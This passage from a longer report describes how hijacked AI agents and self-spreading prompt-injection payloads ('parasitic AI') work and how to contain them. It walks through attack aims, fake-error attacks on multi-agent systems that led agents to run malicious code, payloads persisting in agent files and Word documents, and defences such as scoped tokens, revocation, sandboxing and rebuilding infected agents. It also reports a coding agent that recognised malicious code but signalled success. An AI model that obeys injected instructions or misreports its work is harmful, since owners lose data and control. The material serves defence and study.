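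The other view is that access is itself a form of capability. An agent that works for one company normally sees only that company's files. A parasite with hosts at a manufacturer, its suppliers and its customers could combine information that is normally split between them. Having many hosts would also make it more likely to find something unusually valuable. If 2 percent of agents hold a credential worth stealing, a parasite with 150 randomly chosen hosts has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

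Each view is right about a different kind of problem. When every step in a long chain has to work, the hosts' ability and reliability limit what the parasite can achieve, and extra hosts help only to the extent that it can check their results. The number and variety of hosts matter more when one success among many attempts is enough. The strict version of the first view is too strong even for chains of steps, because the Hugging Face agents learned things together that none of them could have learned alone. It also doesn't apply if a remote controller uses a stronger model than any of the hosts.

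### Which aims suit short, unreliable sessions

Most of the evidence so far concerns software and break-ins, so any ranking of the other aims rests on inference from the limits on a host. Measurements could change that ranking.

Hijacked agents are best suited to stealing data and credentials. The host may already have permission to read what the parasite wants, so the theft can take a single session and very few steps. The hosts don't have to work together, and one host's failure doesn't affect the others. The parasite can test stolen credentials by using them, but it may have trouble telling real documents from ones a host made up.

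Crude sabotage is nearly as easy, because an agent with the right permissions can delete files in one action. But the owner will notice the damage, so each host is likely to be useful only once. Attacking many organisations at once would require hosts that are all available at the same time. Subtle sabotage, such as inserting a software flaw that passes review, is much harder for the model.

An influence campaign tolerates mistakes well, since a few clumsy posts do it little harm. A host can write a post or message in one short session, and hijacked accounts may have real contacts who trust them. But the parasite gets little feedback on whether anyone has changed their mind, and its message may drift as hosts retell it.

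Fraud is harder because it usually involves several dependent steps over days or weeks, and banks, accountants and the victim can all interrupt it. A host that contradicts itself in its third message may undo what the first two achieved. The money also has to reach an account that the parasite can use. But fraud can be profitable even if most attempts fail, so a parasite with many hosts could accept a success rate that would discourage a human criminal working alone.

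Hijacked agents are least suited to long research projects, which may need hundreds of steps that depend on one another, large amounts of computing and reliable judgements about whether a result is right. The Hugging Face agents kept a research effort going for days by handing over notes and dividing the work. But they had large budgets and no competing tasks, and they spent much of their effort on a check that did not exist.

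## Limiting and revoking what an agent may use

A hijacked agent's access comes from its owner, who can limit beforehand what the agent can reach and prepare to revoke that access. The owner can't count on a model to refuse every payload, but these limits still hold after one succeeds.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system folder because it kept usage statistics there, and the same folder held a file of billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save its debugging output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to change that file, but the computer checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it used authority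 from one party to carry out another's request.

A hijacked agent is in the same position. Suppose its owner has connected it to a mail account, and a payload in an email from someone else makes it forward the owner's bank statements to a stranger. The mail service checks the token sent with the request and finds that it is genuine, that the owner connected this agent, and that the agent is allowed to forward mail. Nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from someone else's email, so the service has no reason to refuse.

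Investigators also have difficulty recognising a hijacked agent afterwards. Enterprise Security Tech reports that *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and international partners, covers hijacked agents that approve payments or change contracts while looking legitimate in the audit logs. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic and Microsoft both argued that the federal government's definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

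### Why one agent's refusal is not enough

Models' refusals don't reliably solve the confused deputy problem, because a team of agents can carry out an attack that its members would refuse individually. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) tested three open-source frameworks in which several agents share a job. One agent might read files or browse the web, another might write code and a third might run it, often under a coordinating agent that decides which one acts next.

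The attack was a web page or file disguised as an error message, which made running the attacker's code look like a necessary step in the user's task. One agent read it and reported the error to the coordinator. The coordinator accepted the report, as it would any other from its team, and told another agent to run the code. Running it would have given the attacker control of the computer.

Averaged across models, the main web version worked in 45 to 64 percent of trials, depending on the setup. Older prompt injections succeeded at most 1 percent of the time. Systems running on GPT-4o never ran the malicious code when a user openly asked for it, but they ran it in 58 to 90 percent of trials with the fake error.

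The transcripts show how refusals failed to stop the other agents. In one, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. In several others, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious but still signalled success to the coordinator, which then ordered it to run the code.

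These were 2024 models, and newer ones probably recognise more of these fake errors. The results also varied a lot with the setup, and one framework ran the code from a local file in only 3 percent of trials. The two Gemini models often ran malicious code when a user asked for it directly, so only the OpenAI models clearly refused alone but failed as a team. But the weakness doesn't depend on a particular model, because the agent that sees the suspicious text may not be the one that acts on it. Cutting off network access for the agent that runs code would have stopped this attack, even if the other agents had believed the error message.

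### An identity of its own

The first control is to give the agent an account and credentials separate from its user's. Many people instead give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, lists this habit first among the practices that undermine agent security. With a shared password, a service can't tell the agent from the person, so it can't apply stricter rules to the agent, such as letting Alice transfer money but letting her agent only read the balance. If the agent is hijacked, Alice also can't lock it out without locking herself out.

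Companies already have the technology to limit and revoke an agent's access. OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see your calendar, gives the app its own token so that it never needs your password. SPIFFE, another standard, gives each running program a short-lived cryptographic identity and replaces it automatically. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that SPIFFE relies on controlling the machines the program runs on. SPIFFE therefore works inside one company but doesn't easily extend to an agent that deals with several.

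A separate identity also has to be more than a copyable key. Moltbook gave each agent on its social network what amounted to a password. Nolan (2026) reported in February, in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, that the security firm Wiz had found a single key in the website's code that opened the main database. The database held about 1.5 million of these passwords, along with private messages and tens of thousands of email addresses. Anyone who found the key could have impersonated popular agents and rewritten their posts without logging in.

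The ability to rewrite posts would have been more useful to a parasitic AI than the passwords, because the AI could have put a payload into posts by accounts that other agents already followed without hijacking the agents that wrote them. Shorter-lived passwords would not have helped much while the database was open, because an intruder could have read each new one as Moltbook issued it.

### Permissions for one task

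The principle of least privilege is to grant only what a task requires. An agent that schedules meetings needs the calendar but not the mailbox, and it needs the calendar only while it is scheduling. Older access systems made such limits hard to set, since an API key (a fixed string that a program sends with each request) typically opens everything a service offers. Newer systems can be much more specific. For example, an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests can describe a single payment, including the amount and the recipient.

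Agents that run on their owner's computer, under the owner's account, usually have access to everything the owner does. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of tools for building software. These versions stayed available for about five hours. The malicious code looked for AI coding tools from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the computers where it was installed. It ran them with their permission prompts switched off and told them to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then publicly posted what it had collected on the victims' own GitHub accounts. The security company Wiz counted more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leak.

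This was ordinary malware that used AI tools. It involved no prompt injection, and no agent spread it further. The malware already had the developer's permissions and could have searched the disk itself, so restricting the AI tools alone would not have stopped it. But a payload that hijacked one of those tools would have had the same access. NIST recommends running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer that contains only the files the agent needs.

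### How long a stolen credential works

API keys often stay valid for months or years, and anyone who has a copy can use them. Replacing them with tokens that expire quickly reduces what a thief can accumulate. If thieves steal credentials at a steady rate and nobody revokes any, the number they can use at a given moment is

usable credentials = number stolen per day × lifetime in days

Suppose a parasitic AI steals 200 new credentials a day. If each lasts 90 days, it has 200 × 90 = 18,000 working credentials at any time. If each lasts one hour, it has 200/24, or about 8. If it instead steals them at random points in their lifetimes, both figures fall by half, but the shorter lifetime still reduces the total by a factor of 2,160.

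With only eight working credentials, a parasitic AI could not attack hundreds of organisations at once or search a large collection of credentials for the most valuable ones. But it would still get 200 new credentials every day, and software can do a lot in an hour. South therefore suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, as well as how long it lasts. An agent that makes 50 requests a minute could make 3,000 with a one-hour token, but a token limited to 20 requests would stop working within half a minute.

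Another defence ties the token to a secret key that stays with the agent. Under a standard called DPoP, the agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it.

None of this works against an agent that is still hijacked. It doesn't need to steal a token, because it requests a new one whenever the old one expires, and it signs its requests with the right key. How long it keeps access depends on how long the owner takes to notice. If a parasitic AI takes over 20 agents a day and owners take ten days on average to cut one off, the AI has about 200 agents with valid tokens at any time, whether those tokens last an hour or 90 days. To stop such an agent, somebody has to suspend its identity so that the token system stops issuing it new ones.

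### Recording who acts for whom

If an agent uses its owner's token, the service's records show only the owner. South recommends tokens that identify both the user who granted the authority and the agent using it. Investigators can then list everything a suspect agent did, and a service can block one agent without blocking its user.

Agents also pass work to other agents, and each agent should get less authority than the one that gave it the work. Suppose Alice's assistant can read her mail and calendar, and asks a helper agent to find a free afternoon. The helper needs to read only the calendar. If that is all it can read, a payload in a meeting invitation that takes over the helper can't use it to read her mail.

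The assistant can narrow a token like this in two ways. It can ask a central server for a weaker token, which takes time at every step but keeps all the tokens under one system's control. Or it can use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets anyone holding a token add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The second method builds on Hardy's proposal for the compiler, that permission should come with the request instead of belonging permanently to the program. If the user had needed to supply the permission to write to the billing file, they could not have overwritten it.

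However, a complete chain of names doesn't solve the confused deputy problem. If Alice's assistant sends her files somewhere because of instructions in a stranger's email, the token will correctly record that the assistant acted for Alice, but not that she never asked for this. A more relevant idea is to track where an agent's prompts and input data came from, and use that to decide what the agent may do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), lists this among its areas of interest.

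### Separating reading from sending

Simon Willison, quoted by Nolan, calls the most dangerous combination of abilities the "lethal trifecta". The agent can read private data, take in text from outsiders, and communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these abilities prevents a payload from sending the owner's secrets to a stranger. A self-copying payload also reproduces through reading and sending, so separating the two lowers R as well as reducing theft.

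OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. An attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the agent) and a "sink" (an ability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). The post compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The worker's employer caps the refunds because it expects that customers will sometimes deceive the worker. OpenAI takes this approach because filters for malicious text usually miss well-developed attacks. One such attack from 2025 looked like a routine message about staff restructuring and worked half the time in testing.

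Safe Url checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. This is well suited to stopping data theft, but it may do less against the payload containing an instruction to quote a whole email in the assistant's reply, because the user wanted to send the recipient a reply anyway.

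The separation also has to last longer than a session. An agent might read a web page on Monday with sending switched off, save the payload in a persistent file, and load it on Tuesday with sending switched on. The agent follows the rule in each session but can still send the payload. To prevent this, the harness would have to mark any file the agent writes after reading outside text and switch sending off whenever the agent loads that file.

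### Asking a person

Some actions, such as paying an invoice or deleting a database, are useful enough to allow but too risky for an agent to take on its own. Joint guidance from Australia and its partners advises keeping human approval for high-impact actions, according to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*.

Human approval works only if requests for it are rare. South describes an agent told to move an advertising budget around, which might make hundreds of changes within seconds, too many for anyone to review individually. NIST compares the result to an attack in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "allow" to make them stop.

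Suppose an agent asks a user for approval 200 times a day, and the user reads one request in ten carefully enough to catch a hostile one. A hostile request then has a 90 percent chance of approval. If the agent asked only three times a day and the user read nine in ten requests carefully, the chance would be 10 percent. NIST mentions "flight plans", in which the user approves a whole plan in advance, as one way to ask less often. The harness then has to stop the agent if it departs from the plan.

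It also matters who writes the approval request. Under the CIBA standard, the request can be sent to the user's phone while the agent carries on with other work, and the agent can attach an explanation. If the agent is hijacked, the payload influences that explanation. The user should therefore see the recipient, the amount or the exact text to be sent, taken directly from the pending action. NIST warns of a similar weakness in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common way of connecting agents to tools. MCP lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task, and an attacker could misuse this to ask for a password.

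### Revocation that reaches every service

A token may keep working for a while after its owner revokes it. Many services check only the issuer's signature and the expiry date, without contacting the issuer, so they accept a revoked token until it expires or the service is notified. Short lifetimes therefore also limit how long a revoked token can be used.

South calls revocation "largely unsolved" for chains of agents. An owner who cuts off the main agent has no clear way to recall the restricted tokens it has already passed to helper agents, which may have passed them on again. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework solves part of this problem by letting one service notify others almost immediately that an account is compromised or a session has ended, but it helps only with services that have adopted it.

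Revoking stolen tokens can end an attacker's access to many organisations at once, as it did in the Salesloft case in August 2025. Salesloft's chat assistant, Drift, connected to customers' systems through OAuth tokens. Google's threat intelligence team reported that between 8 and 18 August an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records of their own clients. More than 700 organisations may have been affected. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce ended this access for every customer by revoking all of Drift's active Salesforce tokens.

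But this didn't end the incident. On 28 August, Google announced that the attacker had also stolen tokens for other services and had used some to read email in a small number of Google Workspace accounts. It advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. The attacker had also searched the exported Salesforce data for passwords and cloud keys. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable those passwords and keys, so each customer had to find and replace its own.

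The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire. Limiting access tokens to one hour would have made little difference, because whoever held the refresh tokens could keep getting new ones.

An owner who discovers a hijacked agent should first suspend its identity, since otherwise the agent can replace tokens as fast as the owner revokes them. The owner should then revoke the existing tokens, including those of any helpers, and after that replace every password or key that the agent could have read. South also recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity at every connected service, because an identity that has only lost its tokens may keep its registrations and trusted status. An owner who wants the agent back must then remove the payload before issuing a new identity.

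### The standards in late 2026

| Control | Established standards | Newer or unfinished work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | OAuth 2.0, SPIFFE | WIMSE, for programs that work across several systems; an agent format for SCIM, the standard for managing accounts |
| Permissions per task | Rich Authorization Requests | AuthZEN, a common way for services to ask a central system whether to allow an action |
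| Short-lived tokens | OAuth 2.0, DPoP | NIST's draft guidance on protecting tokens |
| Delegation | OAuth Token Exchange | Transaction Tokens; an OAuth extension for agents acting for users |
| Human approval | CIBA | Approved "flight plans" |
| Revocation | SCIM, for deleting accounts | Wider use of Shared Signals; OpenID Provider Commands, for ending a user's sessions elsewhere |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, maintains OAuth and most of its extensions. NIST is trying to show how to use these standards together for agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, still listed the project as collecting comments in mid-November on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*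 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). It had published a summary of the responses but not the step-by-step guide it planned.

The project also concentrates on companies. Booth and colleagues leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and say that future versions could cover agents run by individuals. According to NIST's August post, work on giving consumers' agents their own credentials is at an early stage. For now, the standards are furthest along for agents whose owners already have security staff, although many of the easiest hosts for a parasitic AI are personal agents like those on Moltbook.

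### How the limits fail

Restricting an agent's token does little good if the owner has left an old key with full access in a file that the agent can read. NIST notes that people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown files. OpenClaw uses Markdown, a plain text format, for its persistent files. A key pasted into one of these, MEMORY.md, would enter the model's context at the start of each session, where an instruction in a payload could make the model reveal it.

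Older services that accept only a simple key cause a related problem. South suggests putting a gateway in front of them that checks the agent's restricted token and then uses the old key on the agent's behalf. This is sensible as long as the agent can't reach the service directly. But the gateway is now itself a deputy with broad authority, and if its rules are too loose, the restrictions on the agent's token have little effect.

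An agent's permissions also tend to accumulate. People add a permission for one project and don't remove it afterwards, and since the agent works normally with too much access, nothing prompts the owner to check. The owner could instead set every permission to expire unless someone renews it.

Agents that operate a browser by clicking and typing bypass many of these controls. They work in the user's logged-in session, so their actions look like the user's to the website, and South calls telling the two apart "nearly impossible". The owner can use a separate browser profile that is logged in only to the sites the task needs, but this gives up some of the convenience that makes such agents attractive.

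The hardest problem with limiting an agent's permissions is probably the inconvenience to its owner. Booth and colleagues ask how to define least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. Suppose a task needs ten permissions, and the owner has a 95 percent chance of anticipating each. The agent will finish without interruption about 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰). An owner who has to step in on four tasks out of ten will be tempted to grant every permission, and the coding tools in the Nx attack had a setting that allowed this.

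The Australian Signals Directorate avoids part of this conflict by advising organisations to introduce agents gradually and keep them to low-risk tasks. This is sound advice for a hospital or a power company, but most people install an agent to handle their mail and money. For them, NIST argues that the secure path also has to be the easy one. The harness should therefore start with narrow permissions and, when a task needs another, offer to add it for that task only. An owner in a hurry then doesn't have to choose between an agent that keeps stopping and one with no limits.

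## Cleaning an infected agent

Suspending a hijacked agent's identity cuts the payload off from the owner's accounts but leaves the payload on the host. If the owner restarts the agent with new credentials, the payload can use those too.

Clearing the chat history doesn't clean an infected agent, because the harness refills the context window from files and memory at the next session. Microsoft (2026) found many real attempts to exploit this persistence, in which links to AI assistants carried instructions to remember a certain company as the one to recommend. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* describes a related flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A malicious web page could make Copilot save a false memory, which persisted across sessions until the user deleted it by hand. Microsoft has since fixed that flaw.

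### How AgentWorm survived restarts

Zhang and colleagues tested how well a payload persists in OpenClaw, and the latest version of their study covers 2,250 trials with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful actions. A trial counted as a success only if the payload got into AGENTS.md, ran after a restart, and appeared in the agent's answer to a routine message. This happened in 63 percent of trials, ranging from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with Minimax-M2.5. The first version, published in March as *ClawWorm*, reported 64.5 percent over 1,800 trials with four models. Malicious skills were the most effective route, at 82 percent.

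The payload added two entries to AGENTS.md. One was a step in the agent's startup routine for each session, and the other was a general rule that made the agent pass the payload on when it replied in a shared channel. If the owner deleted only the startup entry, the agent would still spread the infection.

In a separate test, all 90 infected agents still had the payload in the file after five restarts. None removed it on its own. The agents repeated the harmful action after 78 to 90 percent of restarts, depending on the route.

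Some hosts spread the payload without carrying out its harmful action. Kimi-K2.5 saved the payload in 65 percent of trials and passed it on in 55 percent, but ran the harmful action in 48 percent, because it often refused the command after the restart.

The success rates are probably higher than an attacker would get in practice. The test channels carried little other traffic, nobody was watching them, and the infected agent could make three attempts of up to eight turns each.

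### Isolating the host and keeping the evidence

The owner should stop the harness and any helper agents the host started, disconnect the machine from the network, and turn off anything that could wake the agent, such as OpenClaw's timer. The owner should not ask the agent what happened yet, because a new session loads the payload again.

Before deleting anything, the owner should copy the agent's files, settings, logs and message history, with their timestamps. These records show when the payload arrived, and therefore how old a backup must be to predate it. They also show where the payload came from and which other agents received it, so the owner can warn people. The owner must store the copy where no agent searches, because it could infect any agent that reads it.

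### Where a payload can survive

| Place | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Persistent files | Lines the owner did not write, in every file that the harness loads |
| Memory stores and saved summaries | Standing orders or preferences that the owner never gave |
| Installed skills | Skills the owner did not choose, or ones that edit persistent files |
| Scheduled tasks | New tasks, and changed notes that the agent reads when it wakes |
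| Settings and startup scripts | Added commands, disabled approvals, a changed address for the model |
| Download folders and code repositories | Instruction files from somebody else |
| Shared documents | Hidden text, and ordinary sentences addressed to an AI |
| Messages | The message that brought the payload, and copies that the agent sent |

Checking only the best-known files would miss most of the places where a payload can be stored. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used automated source-code analysis to search three unnamed open-source harnesses and found 31 places where a payload could be stored and later reach the model. Only five fed the system prompt. The other 26 fed the user's part of the prompt, where models obeyed the payload more often, although Zha and Wang have not yet published the rates. Notes for scheduled tasks were among the most dangerous because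 the harness reads them automatically.

The harness also affects how much has to be searched. In Hermes Agent, which Zhang and colleagues tested as an alternative to OpenClaw, all sessions on a machine share one SOUL.md, so one infected file affects all of them. Hermes loads a skill's full text only when the agent needs it, so a malicious skill can stay inactive for weeks. Its scanner blocked the original payloads but missed versions that the team had adapted to the scanner, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

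### Word documents and download folders

Some payloads don't need to enter the agent's own files. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed this with Copilot for Word, which drafts documents from other documents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes his test, in which a market analysis contained instructions in small white text on a white background. Word removes colour and font size before it passes text to the model, so the model read the instructions like any others. Copilot halved every financial figure in the report it was drafting and copied the hidden instructions into it. The same thing happened when Måløy used that report, without the original file, as a source for the next quarter's report.

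Resetting Copilot would not have helped, because the payload was only in the documents. Each new copy required somebody to draft or edit a document with an infected one as a source, but the user didn't have to pick that source. In one test, Copilot searched the user's online storage and chose the malicious file itself, from outside the folder that held the other sources.

Måløy reported the problem on 6 March 2026 and published it on 28 July. Microsoft tried to fix it twice in between. According to iTnews, a new editing feature in April blocked his original wording but not a revised one, and he got past a model upgrade of 14 July within a day. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the fixes stopped particular payloads but left the underlying weakness open. *W Microsoft Word można zaszyć robaka. Potrafi zrobić duże spustoszenie* (Telepolis.pl) reports that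 a further fix was in preparation, but Microsoft does not appear to have announced a complete one since. Måløy's disclosure reports no real attacks using the method.

Cleaning up after such an attack means checking the documents one by one. Mynavi News' *Copilot悪用の新たなサイバー攻撃、Word文書からAIワーム拡散* (2026) suggests selecting all the text, which can reveal hidden passages, but warns that a payload may also consist of normal, visible sentences. Saving the file as plain text shows roughly what the model receives. The owner also has to restore whatever the payload changed, since deleting the hidden text would leave the halved figures in place. Måløy has proposed that generated documents record their sources and the changes the model made. This would make infected files much easier to trace, though it wouldn't prevent an infection.

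Download folders need the same care. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company Forever Security found a planted AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like engineering notes but contained instructions for coding agents to install a malicious package and send out the user's session tokens. The company believes a browser saved the file from a compromised website, since websites can put some files in that folder without asking. The company reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and on Claude Code.

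As far as the report shows, the planted file did not copy itself, so this was an injection and not a worm. The file still matters for cleaning, because an owner could rebuild the agent's whole workspace and then start the agent in a folder that still contains it. Forever Security expects no patch, because the agents are meant to follow AGENTS.md files. It advises people never to start an agent in Downloads and to look for instruction files they did not write. They should also check whether the agent's settings send its model requests to an unfamiliar address.

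### Rebuilding and testing

Editing the payload out of each file is risky because the owner has to find every entry. It is safer to erase the agent's installation, reinstall the harness from its official source, and restore the owner's files from a copy that predates the infection. If the payload arrived 20 days ago and the owner keeps only two weeks of backups, every backup may contain it. In that case, the owner has to start with the default files and add their own instructions by hand. If the infected agent changed startup scripts or ran unknown programs, the owner also needs to reinstall the operating system.

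Having a model summarise an infected agent's old memories and importing only the summary may not remove the malicious instructions. Zha and Wang built an automated system that produces payloads meant to survive summarising and paraphrasing, and they report that these kept their instructions better than ordinary payloads did, again without giving rates. Copying a few facts by hand, such as names and dates, is slower but much safer.

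The owner should revoke the old credentials at the start and create new ones on a different, clean device. The new credentials should stay off the host until it passes its tests, which can use fake ones.

For the tests, the owner restarts the agent several times in isolation, opens every skill, runs every scheduled task and sends routine messages from a second test agent. They then compare the files with the clean copy. If an infected agent repeats the harmful action after 78 percent of restarts, and restarts are independent, the chance that it does nothing in five restarts is

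(1 − 0.78)⁵ ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,000. This is reassuring only for payloads that act at startup. Carriers without symptoms would pass, and so would a payload that acts only on a certain date or in a certain chat, which is why the comparison of files matters more than the agent's behaviour. When the agent passes, the owner can first reconnect it to accounts it only reads from, and allow it to send messages later.

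### Keeping the payload from coming back

A rebuilt agent with its old settings is as vulnerable as before. Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of protection on four of their models. Without protection, the attack succeeded 65 percent of the time. Adding general advice to be careful to the agents' files lowered this to 55 percent. The strictest warning, against ever changing their own files because of a message, web page or skill, lowered it to 37 percent. This warning was far less effective than the one-paragraph warning was against the mind-virus payloads, probably because AgentWorm's payload looked like routine setup. Agents often read the warning and the payload in the same file and followed the payload, which gave more concrete steps.

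Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped all the harmful actions, but 75 percent of agents still saved the payload and 70 percent still passed it on. OpenClaw edits files through a separate tool that the restriction does not cover. Running all tools in a sandbox reduced every measure to zero, because OpenClaw discarded any change to AGENTS.md when the session ended.

The zero for spreading should be treated with some caution, because the team tested spreading with a new message in a fresh channel, where a payload that was never saved had no chance to spread. Zha and Wang found that an agent without permission to write files could still pass a payload on. Sandboxing also has to come after cleaning, because an already infected AGENTS.md would continue to load.

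Few owners seem to use this protection. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had the sandbox turned on. Of the 36 that came from users' backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't stop a payload that arrives in a message. One owner tried approving each command but gave up because it took 20 to 30 minutes a day.

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, is designed for agents that have to keep notes and read outside text. The attack it addresses passed through three agents in a row, including agents on different harnesses, with no human action after the first message. Every such attack has the same order of events:

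tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

A tainted write puts text that an outsider may have influenced into a file. An exposed read brings that text back into the model's context, perhaps weeks later. High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing memory. Each of these events can be harmless by itself, so ordinary permissions don't stop the sequence.

In RTW-A, the harness labels every tainted file and does not load one while the agent can still take high-risk actions. Ordinary programs may still process the file if they return only limited output, such as an error code. The agent cannot change the files that define its identity and main rules. New memories go into a holding area, and the harness promotes only those that fit a fixed format, have little authority and expire. When the agent must read outside text, such as an email, the harness blocks high-risk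 actions or requires approval for them until it resets the context or an outside check clears the text.

In tests on one of the three harnesses, RTW-A blocked every attack Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and they report that normal work continued. They haven't published its success rates or how much it slows an agent down. They also prove that the sequence can't be completed, but the proof assumes that the harness intercepts every relevant read and action. An agent that could open files directly from the command line might get around RTW-A.

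In practice, an assistant that reads email all day would nearly always count as contaminated, and its owner would face a stream of approval requests, which people learn to approve without reading. The proof also assumes that the agent is clean when RTW-A is installed. If an owner installed it on an infected agent and accepted the agent's files as the trusted version, the defence would protect the payload from deletion. If the agent was clean at the start, the labels would make a later clean-up quicker, because they mark the files that the agent wrote after reading outside text.

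### Cleaning a hundred agents

Suppose a company has 100 agents that work together, and all are infected. Each infected agent would infect one other every two days if the rest were clean. With *I* infected agents, the number of new infections per day is about

0.5 × *I* × (100 − *I*)/100

If staff clean one agent and reconnect it while the other 99 are still infected, it catches the payload again after two days on average. If they clean ten a day, the number of infected agents falls to about 72 and stays there, because 72 infected agents reinfect ten others a day. New infections peak at 12.5 a day, when half the agents are infected, so staff have to clean more than that each day to clear the infection.

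| Agents cleaned per day | Time until none is infected | Total cleanings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Never, about 72 stay infected | No limit |
| 13 | 55 days | About 710 |
| 20 | 9 days | About 190 |
| 50 | 2.4 days | About 120 |
| All 100 at once | Immediately | 100 |

The same staff could have ended the outbreak with ten cleanings a day if they had started when fewer than about 28 agents were infected. The figures are averages based on the assumptions that staff always know which agents are infected and that cleaning never makes an agent immune.

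Zhang and colleagues reach a similar result with the SIS model. Even if owners cleaned half of all infected agents in every cycle, 37 to 58 percent would remain infected, depending on the model. At their average success rate, the same amount of cleaning ended the outbreak when each agent had one contact per cycle instead of five.

A simultaneous reset is therefore necessary when cleaned agents can still catch the payload, remain in contact with infected ones, and get reinfected as fast as staff can clean them. But only the disconnection has to be simultaneous. If the company stops all 100 agents from exchanging messages and documents on the first day, staff can clean ten a day and finish in ten days. If it can't do without the agents for that long, staff can turn on the sandbox in each agent as they clean it, and ten a day is enough to the extent that the sandbox makes the agents immune.

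A reset can also leave an infection behind. If the procedure fails on 2 percent of agents, the chance that at least one of the 100 is still infected is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87 percent. Two missed agents would infect half the group again in about eight days if nobody intervened. An infected document in a shared folder could have the same effect even if every agent were clean, so staff have to check the documents before the agents reconnect.

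### Whether one agent can cure another

In the mind-virus study, some agents persuaded an infected partner to rewrite its SOUL.md, which cured the partner and left it better protected. If agents did this reliably, a population could clean itself faster than any staff could.

The transcripts show that a cure can happen, but not how often one would succeed against a payload designed to resist it. None of the 90 AgentWorm hosts cured itself. The curing agent also has to read the payload, and could become infected by doing so. Måløy makes this point about filters that use a model to check text: "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection."

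A cure delivered by conversation also depends on the same weakness as the infection, an agent's willingness to change its core files because another agent asked. An owner who uses a sandbox or sealed files to prevent such changes blocks the cure as well. A cure that told each host to pass it on would itself be a self-spreading payload. Well-defended agents should refuse it, and it could change as hosts retold it.

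An agent can still help with the search if it has no way to act on what it reads. The owner could run it on an isolated machine with copies of the infected host's files, but no credentials and no tools for writing or sending. It would return only file names and line numbers, and a person or an ordinary program would then check those lines against the clean copy. The agent might miss a payload or follow one that told it to report nothing, so the owner can use its report to flag more files but shouldn't use it to clear any.

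## How computer worm outbreaks were ended

A company can disconnect its own hundred agents at once, but nobody can do this to agents with thousands of different owners. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves between computers over a network, have posed this problem since 1988. The record isn't very encouraging. Of five major outbreaks between 1988 and 2017, two stopped growing because of something in the worm's own code. In a third, the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable computer before anyone could respond.

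### The Morris worm, 1988

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes four ways it got in: a debugging feature in a mail program, a flaw in a program for looking up other users, guessed passwords, and logins that one computer accepted from another without a password. The worm destroyed nothing, but it infected the same computers repeatedly, and the accumulated copies slowed them to a halt. Copies usually checked whether another was already running, but one in seven skipped the check.

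Nobody knows how many computers the 1988 Morris worm infected. The press reported 6,000. According to GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, that figure came from taking an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected and applying it to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate.

University programmers ended the outbreak at most sites within two days by analyzing the worm's code and publishing fixes. Berkeley sent out a fix for the mail program before six the next morning. That afternoon, staff at Purdue found that computers with this fix had been reinfected. As Spafford notes, people at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the fix wasn't enough, but had not told everyone else.

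Many sites also disconnected themselves, and the US military cut the mail links between its own network and the research network for almost a day. Disconnecting protected computers that were still clean, but news of the fixes travelled over the same network. A warning that Spafford mailed at 8:18 a.m. reached the University of Maryland at 9 p.m. Owners who disconnect their agents will have the same problem if they normally receive warnings through those agents. These owners need another channel, and the warnings shouldn't include the payload in a form that an agent might read and obey.

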